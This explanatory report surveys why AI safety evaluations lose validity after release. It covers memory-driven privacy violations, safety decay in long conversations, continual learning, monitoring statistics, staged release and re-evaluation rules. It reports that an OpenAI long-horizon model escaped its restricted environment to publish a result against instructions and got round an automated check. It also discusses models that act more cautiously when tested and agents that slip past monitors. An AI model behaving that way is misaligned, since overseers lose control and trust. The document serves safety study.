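A memory-induced violation requires the agent to retrieve something unsuitable first, so software can check the retrieved material before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the question with those in the retrieved material, and uses other features such as the age of each item. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect items, answer without memory or send the case for review.

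The monitor's recall, the share of violations that it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its F1 scores were lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published scores imply a precision of about 0.54 in one setting and 0.40 in the other, so nearly half of the warnings were false in the first and about 60% in the second. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over the eight designs. The monitor still had a higher F1 than rival methods based on US privacy rules for medical and student records.

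The proportion of false warnings would be much higher in ordinary use, where violations are rarer than among hard probes. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, a precision of 0.54 means that the monitor flagged about 35% of the safe cases. At that rate, if one message in 100 led to a violation, about 97% of the warnings would be false. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the model answer without memory, but a human reviewer could not keep up. The recall figures also depend on the automated labels, about half of which the annotators rejected.

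### Long conversations

An assistant without persistent memory still accumulates state within a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

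Outside testers at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found something similar. According to their report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted responses in brief exchanges but performed dramatically worse in longer conversations that resembled how teenagers use them. The report describes guardrails that weakened over time and warning signs that the chatbots missed.

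Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline over many more turns. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate safety classifier labelled every response. The table shows the share labelled safe.

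| Model | Request | First response | Sixth response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for the sixth response come from ten conversation trees for each model and request. Each side gave two alternative replies at every turn, and the figures include every branch. For the 51st response, Salmani and Lewis followed 2,500 single conversations in each case. The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, yet the assistant's responses kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which remain in the conversation, encourage further ones. They also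 note that the classifier can rate a follow-up as harmless even when it still serves the original aim.

Salmani and Lewis kept scoring conversations that had already failed, so the rates in the table are not hazards. If one concession leads to the next, a conversation that fails early lowers the rate at every later turn. The study also covers only two requests and an unusually stubborn user, and no person checked the classifier's labels.

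The effect depends heavily on the subject and the user. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model's internal activity to measure how far it moved from its usual assistant persona. In 100 simulated conversations on each kind of subject, the model drifted furthest when users worked through emotional problems or discussed philosophy and AI self-awareness, and only slightly in coding and writing. These results suggest that a long coding session is a poor test of how a model will behave in a long conversation about someone's distress, though drift is not itself a harmful answer.

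*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a much smaller change with length. When the researchers continued simulated mental-health conversations that had stopped early, bringing them to ten turns, the average score for concerning behaviour rose by 5.4%. Length alone cannot explain the contrast with Salmani and Lewis, whose models had already deteriorated badly by the sixth response. The user's persistence and the choice of model probably matter as much. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) points out that real conversations often last tens or hundreds of rounds, and that researchers have rarely studied how they develop.

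OpenAI has worked on the problem since its statement. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI ran the test itself. It chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the error rate doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

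By May 2026, OpenAI was also storing information to make ChatGPT safer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. With the new measures, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so these figures do not show how often the model still fails. They do show that accumulated state can reduce risk as well as increase it.

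Sometimes the user's situation changes more than the model does. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 sessions between users and an assistant with memory, basing the users on chat histories that 22 people had donated. Halfway through, the simulated user went through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In 14,256 simulations, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well after the crisis than in the same stretch of conversations without one. It often recommended steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled.

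Explicitly unproductive advice was rare, but the assistant often left out steps that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning what to do next. A test that scores one response at a time would miss most of this, because the same suggestion can be right in one week and premature in another. The hazard here depends on what has happened to the user, so it need not rise steadily as the memory ages.

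Like a rising hazard within a run, a decline within conversations can make a test too optimistic even if the deployment doesn't get riskier from month to month. Suppose 98% of responses come early in a conversation and fail once in 100,000 times, while the other 2% come late and fail once in 1,000. The average failure rate is three in 100,000, about three times what a test of opening messages would show. Testers could correct for this by including long conversations, provided the mix of short and long ones stays the same. Persistent memory is harder to deal with because the memory gets older as the deployment continues.

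### Models that learn from their users

So far the weights have stayed fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model instead updates its weights from its interactions while people are using it. The essay's example is a coding assistant called CodeBot that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Even if evaluators tested CodeBot thoroughly before release, after six months people are using a model with different weights, so the evaluation is effectively out of date.

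The essay describes three ways this could happen without anyone attacking the system. First, CodeBot could gain abilities, for instance by learning about security flaws from researchers who discuss them legitimately. Second, it could become less willing to refuse. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction may come to treat objections as a sign that it should comply. Third, it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of an evaluation and answer them more cautiously. Retesting would then give a reassuring result that did not apply to ordinary use.

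The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes learning that changes a model's weights from memory kept in stored documents. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The same weights also hold the model's safety training, which further learning could overwrite. The initiative's essay suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which might deteriorate before the behaviour does, but says the tools for this do not exist yet. It also proposes limits on how far a model may drift before someone has to test it again.

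The essay holds that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the developer's next update, but in the experiments with persistent memory, behaviour changed without an update. Repairing a memory can also be difficult. Some of the designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested replace the original messages with summaries, so there may be no separate record of the harmful fact to delete. Telling an agent to disregard a fact isn't reliable either. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) gave five small models 24 scripted tests in which someone had withdrawn a stored fact, and each model failed between three and nine of them.

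In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale and suggested that it might still be fairly far off. In May, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still described training updates during deployment as a speculative future possibility. Both are judgements by outsiders, and the Initiative complains that companies reveal little about how often they update their models. On this evidence, the three scenarios remain warnings about a way of building AI systems that companies have not publicly adopted for their leading models.

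### Motivations after release

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises a related concern about models whose weights stay fixed. Before using a new model internally, developers assess whether it has harmful aims, such as acting against the company's interests, and cite the result in a risk report. Redwood Research argues that a model could begin with largely harmless motivations and develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment. The dangerous motivations might at first appear only rarely, in situations that arise in real work but not in the assessment. The assessment would then be accurate only for the start of the deployment.

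The author considers this the most plausible way AI systems could come to work consistently against their developers in the near future. He or she thought it quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at secrecy and long-term planning, but expects the risk to grow as models improve and as companies let them retain more state. As an example of a trait that spread during deployment, the author cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, though that failure was conspicuous and public rather than hidden and coordinated.

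Redwood Research also judged that Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos handled the issue reasonably well, while the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not discuss it. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control but left out this possibility. Anthropic's analysis still seemed detached from the rest of its report, since the sections that assess total risk never referred to it. The post recommends that those sections consider whether a model's motivations remain stable over the deployment.

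Part of the dispute is over how much can be inferred from earlier deployments. Anthropic's main reason for confidence was that Mythos could not carry out long-term plans secretly enough to escape notice, and Redwood Research largely agreed. A company might also argue that its previous models showed no such change, so a slightly better one probably won't either. The post calls this argument somewhat reasonable when the deployments are alike, but weaker with every gain in ability, because the author expects greater ability to make the failure possible. Like extrapolation from test queries, extrapolation from earlier models fails if the next case differs in kind.

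### What developers can do about changing state

The strongest objection to this view is that a developer can avoid much of the rise in risk by limiting what an agent retrieves. In the best experiment supporting the view, the risk stayed nearly flat with short-term memory but kept rising with other designs. The letter-sorting system described earlier avoids the rise entirely because it starts a new session for every letter.

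However, an agent that forgets last month's messages also forgets corrections, preferences and prohibitions. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models avoid outdated facts, resolve contradictions, keep one person's data from another and respect earlier restrictions. Standard retrieval and a filter that favours recent memories both did worse than no filtering. The study used 120 scripted episodes and small models, so it provides little evidence about the leading systems. Its result is compatible with the success of short-term memory in the other study because Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted only the harm that memory added, whereas many of the *MemRiskBench* tasks are impossible to complete safely without remembering something. Developers therefore have to decide what an agent should forget, and limiting memories by age alone is a crude way to do it.

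Developers can also test the effects of long use before release. Al-Tawaha and colleagues simulated months of use by replaying messages, and a company could do the same, running its usual safety tests with an empty memory, a moderately full one and a very full one. If the failure rate levelled off, the company would have better grounds for extrapolating to longer use. If the rate was still climbing at the longest history tested, the company would know that it couldn't forecast the risk beyond that point. The histories would still be invented or taken from old records, and the largest memory in the experiments with tool-using agents was 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words.

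## The view that safety must be watched continuously after release

Replaying old messages can show how an agent's behaviour changes as its memory fills, but real users will do things that no replay contains. People who favour continuous monitoring therefore treat deployment as a source of evidence. They want developers to look for failures during real use and act on what they find, if necessary by switching the system off. A decision to release then depends on both test results and how quickly the developer could notice and reverse a mistake.

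### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) argues for monitoring from the company's own experience. OpenAI had built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and had announced two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

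In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to share a result only within the company, but the rules of the public contest the model was working on called for public submissions. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then submitted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. On another task, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and it worked around an automated check that blocked its first attempt. Controls that judge one action at a time can miss such sequences, because each step can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

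OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained them to improve. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the session until the user has examined it. The company then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

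The company concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It wants developers to combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back, and to write better tests based on what they learn in deployment.

OpenAI is reporting on itself here, and it gives almost no rates. It does not state how many runs it monitored, how many went wrong or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 10% to 40% or from 60% to 95%. The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine, and only a timeout prevented damage.

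The public submission also happened during an internal evaluation, so longer tests with closer observation might have revealed that failure before staff began using the model. OpenAI partly accepts this point, since it now wants evaluations to last as long as real runs. Its experience is stronger evidence against short tests than against testing in general.

### What developers would have to monitor

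In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed post-release monitoring for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. They reported total attendance of over 250, but their figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. They divided monitoring into six categories.

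| Category | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare with arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operations | Does the service run consistently? | Records lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research covers how users and AI systems influence each other |
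| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Models may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may not appear in any single report |

Some difficulties affect every category. Developers lack trusted standards for choosing methods or tools, and they often don't know how other companies use their models unless those companies tell them. Monitoring also requires money, computing power and the time of experts who are hard to hire. A developer needs a baseline and a threshold to decide when a change is large enough to matter, but workshop participants were unsure how to set either. One participant found it unclear what developers would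 do after a monitor detects something unusual, and without a plan for that, monitoring does not reduce the risk.

Rao and colleagues report wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, which is unsurprising because they chose papers about monitoring and limited the two smaller workshops to people who knew the subject. Their survey is better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of how well monitoring works. Participants disagreed about what "continuous" means. One asked whether the word is meant literally, and others asked when developers should repeat a full evaluation, which is the concern of those who favour scheduled re-testing.

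### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A developer who monitors a system continuously faces a statistical problem that a one-off test avoids. Suppose the developer compares the failure rate in use with the rate before release, and raises an alarm if an ordinary significance test gives a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. If the developer runs the test once, at a time fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

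Each repeat of the test as the data accumulate is another chance for a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with 100 it is about 37%. The chance rises more slowly than it would for independent tests, because each check reuses the earlier data. But it still reaches 100% if the data never stop, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a study of the experiments that companies run on their websites.

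*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) confirmed this with 10,000 simulated comparisons between two identical versions of a website. With repeated ordinary tests, the share that produced a false alarm approached 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found severely inflated false alarm rates in simulated surveys when the researchers checked the results after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. In both studies, methods designed for continuous checking kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

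Such methods are called anytime-valid, because their error guarantee covers every moment at which someone might look. A simple version works like a bet against the system. Suppose a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 1% and wants to detect a rate of 2%. The developer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each reviewed session:

after a failure: multiply the score by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2

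after a success: multiply the score by 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. In both cases the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair or unfavourable game and cannot go into debt. The gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding £20. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the developer checks after every session for years.

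If the failure rate is 2% from the start of monitoring, the score reaches 20 after roughly 800 reviewed sessions on average. If the rate is 5%, it takes about 130. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for a related method, which is expected to detect a change sooner when the change does more harm. To protect against false alarms, an anytime-valid method needs more evidence than a single ordinary test on the same data, so it detects real problems later.

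Podkopaev and Ramdas applied these ideas to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the inputs that do not make the model perform much worse. A chatbot may receive more questions about tax in April, for example, without making more mistakes. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) makes no assumption about the form of the changes, which may be sudden or gradual.

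### Combining human and automated labels

These methods need to know which answers were failures, and people can check only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore add the judgements of a second AI model. This model labels a large number of answers, and a small set of reliable labels corrects its errors. In its basic form, the estimate is:

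estimated failure rate = rate according to the model on the unchecked answers + (true rate − rate according to the model) on the checked answers

Suppose the second model finds failures in 6% of 1,500 unchecked answers. Among 100 answers that people have also checked, the model finds eight failures and people find five. The estimated failure rate is 6% + (5% − 8%) = 3%. The people's labels alone would have given 5%, but the model found failures at a higher rate in these 100 answers than in the unchecked ones, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. If the checked answers are a random sample and their labels are correct, the estimate is right on average even when the second model is poor, though it is noisier.

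The method then calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the rate before release by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a monitor that used only the reliable labels. Both received one correct label at each time step, and theirs also used 15 unlabelled examples.

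In the main test on a language model, the researchers began adding questions that the model could not answer at step 200. The true average risk passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor without automated labels at about step 530. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A third method that used no correct labels raised no alarm during the image test. Better automated labels led to earlier alarms on the language task, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with the weakest labelling model.

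The automated labels modestly shortened the delay after the limit was crossed, by 12% on the language task and 20% on the images. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a developer who wanted no more than 5% would have to wait longer. Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free", meaning that it holds for any kind of shift and any quality of automated labels, but it still requires independent data. It limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will catch a problem by a particular time.

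Averaging over the whole period also makes a late change hard to see. Suppose a system fails in 1% of sessions for 900 days and in 3% from then on. If the limit is 2%, the average since the beginning would not pass it for another 900 days. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods that follow the current risk. A developer could also restart the average every month, but would then have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the months. With one correct label per step, no version of the method could reliably detect a failure that occurs once in a million sessions.

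### Stopping a single run

Monitors can also act within a single conversation or task, as OpenAI's does. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple design in which a separate model scores the output for safety as it appears. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold with labelled examples, so that no more than a chosen share of safe outputs would trigger an alarm.

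On mathematical problems, this monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More complex methods caught more of them, but later. The monitor's success depended mostly on the model that supplied the scores. With a model trained to spot harmful text word by word, it caught almost all harmful outputs in one collection. With a general safety classifier, it caught fewer than 80% in another collection, made up of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers also tried a signal that needs no separate scoring model, the probability that the monitored model gave to each word. When they allowed about 30% false alarms on the mathematical problems, monitors with this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while those with a separate scoring model caught over 90%.

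Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can be no better than the signal it relies on. Their guarantee also requires the labelled examples to come from the same distribution as the deployment, so it may fail when users begin to behave differently. The memory monitor's recall of 97% or more may likewise not hold for new kinds of violation, because the researchers measured it on kinds they already knew about.

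### How many failures happen before someone finds one

Human reviewers can recognise failures that nobody designed a monitor to detect, but they can read only a fraction of the sessions. Suppose they read a random 1% and recognise 90% of the failures they see. Each failure then has a 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 chance of discovery, so the average number of failures up to and including the first one they find is:

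1 / 0.009 ≈ 111

This number doesn't depend on the failure rate, which determines only how long those failures take to happen. At 100,000 sessions a day, a system that fails once in 10,000 sessions has ten failures a day, and reviewers find the first after about 11 days on average. If it fails once in a million sessions, they need about three years. The number also varies a great deal by chance. One time in twenty, reviewers will miss about 330 or more failures before they find one.

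Reading 10% of sessions would reduce the average from 111 to 11. Software that selects suspicious sessions can reduce it further. If the software selects 80% of failures and people read everything it selects, each failure has a 72% chance of discovery, and the average falls to 1.4. But someone has to specify roughly what the software should look for, while a random sample can reveal any kind of failure that a reader would recognise, so a developer who expects surprises needs both methods.

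### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access, monitors how they use the system, and widens access only if the results are good enough. Staging can greatly reduce the number of failures that occur before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 sessions and the developer's staff can review 1,000 sessions a day. The table compares an immediate full release with a first stage small enough for the staff to review every session.

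| | Full release | First stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that staff review | 1% | 100% |
| Failures a day | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average time until staff find a failure | about 11 days | about 11 days |
| Average number of failures by then | 111 | 1.1 |

The advantage of the small stage is that about one failure happens before the developer finds the problem, instead of 111, although the developer finds it no sooner. A developer who releases to few people but still reviews only 1% of sessions loses this advantage, because an average of 111 failures will still occur before the first discovery, though over a longer time.

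A stage can also end before a rare failure occurs. If the failure rate is one in a million sessions, a first stage of 30 days at 1,000 sessions a day has only a 3% chance of containing one. The early users may also differ from later ones, especially if they are the developer's own employees. A month may also be too short for the problems that come with a full memory to appear.

Monitoring can detect a failure only after something has begun to go wrong. By then, more than a hundred people might already have been harmed in the full release described above. Supporters of monitoring can reply that something often goes wrong before the harm occurs. A monitor that reads a whole run can pause it after the first suspicious step, and some software is designed to raise an alert before a conversation fails. This reply is convincing for long tasks with many steps, but weaker for a single harmful answer,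 which a user can read as soon as it appears unless the system holds it back for checking.

Pausing also cannot undo irreversible harm. When OpenAI's model submitted its result publicly, staff quickly closed the submission, but several contest participants had already seen it and used the approach. Six later record entries cite the submission. One came from a model made by Anthropic, a competitor, which had found the submission during another organisation's test. The leak did little obvious damage, but it would have been just as impossible to take back a person's medical records or instructions for a weapon. The incident happened under the kind of limited, supervised conditions that OpenAI recommends.

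Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights, since anyone can keep a copy and run it privately. A participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Their developers can use a staged release only before they publish the weights. For other systems, developers can require human approval before irreversible actions, such as a payment or a public post. This requirement does not protect people if the system can avoid the approval step, as OpenAI's model did when it left its restricted environment.

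### Failures that leave no trace

The review example assumes that reviewers have the same 90% chance of recognising every failure. The average could also be 90% if they always recognised nine out of ten failures and never recognised the tenth. They would find the recognisable failures as quickly as before, but the others could continue for the whole deployment. For instance, a wrong diagnosis can look reasonable to a reader who does not know the patient. Some harms, such as slightly worse advice to thousands of people, are invisible in any one session.

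A model might also hide its behaviour from the monitor or act where it is not monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review in 2026, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A record without alarms from before such a fix is weak evidence of safety, because the monitor may have missed unsafe behaviour.

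One remedy is to have outsiders test the monitor. Developers can also plant known failures among the sessions and count how many their reviewers find, which would replace the assumed 90% with a measurement, at least for failures someone has thought of. If developers keep detailed records, investigators can search them again once they know what to look for. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity broadly since a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Searching old records can help developers find and warn victims, but only after the harm has happened.

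Even when a monitor works, it may not show what needs fixing. Banerjee and Raju (2026) point out in *CENTRY* that methods like those of Zhang and Schirmer detect whether risk has passed a threshold but do not estimate where the risk comes from. A rise in failures could come from new users, an altered tool or a bad memory, and a developer who pauses the system still has to find out which one caused it.

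### The cost to privacy

Staff who review sessions have to read what users wrote, which may include details about their health, their relationships or their employer's secrets. Having software screen every session and pass only suspicious ones to staff can expose more private conversations than random review does. With 100,000 sessions a day, staff reviewing a random 1% sample would read 1,000. Software with a 5% false-alarm rate would send them about 5,000 harmless conversations, in addition to the real failures.

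Developers can also study summaries of many conversations together. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool for analysing how people use its models, and Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on the resulting "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions can help someone identify its user. The law or contracts with business customers may also prevent a company from sharing activity logs without users' consent, so outside researchers often have less data than the developer.

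The trade-off between privacy and monitoring is especially awkward for risks that build up over time. To notice that an assistant's advice to one person has become worse over several months, someone has to link that person's sessions and keep them for that long. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its users' privacy better, but it can't check what happened in the months before a failure.

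## The view that models should be re-evaluated at intervals and after changes

Repeated evaluation means testing a system at set intervals or when a stated change, called a trigger, occurs. Its supporters accept that test results go out of date and want a way to renew them. Retesting lets a company learn whether its system has changed even if it deletes its users' conversations. It can also cover situations that a developer should not wait to observe in real use, such as a skilled biologist asking for help with a weapon.

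A full evaluation takes too much work to run constantly. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that Anthropic consulted 31 specialists for the part on AI-driven research in its August 2026 risk report. Developers therefore have to choose how often to repeat the work and what should prompt an extra round.

To see what repetition can gain, take the system described earlier whose hazard starts at 0.0001 a day and grows as 1 + t/30. Left alone for a year, it has about a 23% chance of at least one failure. Suppose its developer tests it after six months, finds the cause of the growth and removes it, perhaps by clearing a bad memory, so the hazard drops back to 0.0001. The cumulative hazard for each half-year is then

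0.0001 × (182.5 + 182.5²/60) ≈ 0.074

and the lifetime risk over the year falls to about 14%. Testing every three months would lower it to about 9%. No schedule could bring it below the 3.6% of the system with a constant hazard, because these repairs remove only the growth.

### From triggers to a schedule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023, has used both triggers and a schedule for re-evaluating models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment of any model, new or existing, that was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo one. A model qualified if it met either of two conditions.

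One condition was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling both would count as a fourfold increase. The other condition was that "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance with better prompts or tools, so this condition could apply even if the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the improvements themselves.

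The interval was three months until October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits in its notes on that year's revision that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and says it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

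Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved to a schedule of publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Each report sets out how dangerous the company's models are, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic then revised the policy four times in under five months.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the interval. Each report covers "all publicly deployed models as of the coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either from dangerous misbehaviour or from automating research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

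Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models. In the second case, it has 30 days from that finding to publish the analysis, regardless of when its staff began using the model.

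Both triggers depend on a model being more capable or more dangerous than its predecessors. Neither would apply if an old model became less safe because its memory had filled up or its users had changed. The scheduled report would still have to include evaluation results for that model, but the policy does not require new tests, so the results could date from before release.

Outsiders have limited ways to check the reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls them valuable for transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model above the policy's threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, asks for it.

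### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has triggers that cover more kinds of change. Its safety and security chapter concerns the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the European market. They also agree to run lighter tests, which can be automated, over the rest of the model's life at trigger points they define beforehand. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who has access to the model or what tools it can use.

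Signatories also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. If they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification, they must repeat the full assessment and update the report. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the earlier tests were a poor guide to real conditions. When a signatory plans the change itself, it must finish the update before customers receive the new version.

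For their most capable models, signatories update the report at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or if a more capable model will follow within a month. Under the first exception, a company that looked only at weights and tools could wrongly skip an update for an agent with persistent memory, whose behaviour can get worse while both stay the same.

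Monitoring after release, which the Code calls post-market monitoring, is meant to catch such cases. Signatories collect information from sources such as user feedback, incident reports and independent researchers, and use it to decide whether the Model Report needs an update. Monitoring can therefore give them a reason to evaluate the model again.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's requirements are binding. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have signed the Code can use it to show that they meet these duties, and those that have not must show it another way. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

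### What ten runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has evaluated two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, the first checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. Both had the same name, so anyone relying on the April figure might have underestimated the newer version's success rate by half.

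They might also have been right, because the results from ten runs of each checkpoint do not establish that the two differed. If both had the same chance of success, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% in April and 26% to 88% in May. After three successes in April, the second checkpoint would have needed nine in May for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

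Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. Testers would need 40 to 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rare failures would require an impractical number of runs, roughly 235,000 of each version for the same chance of detecting a rise from one to two failures per 10,000 runs.

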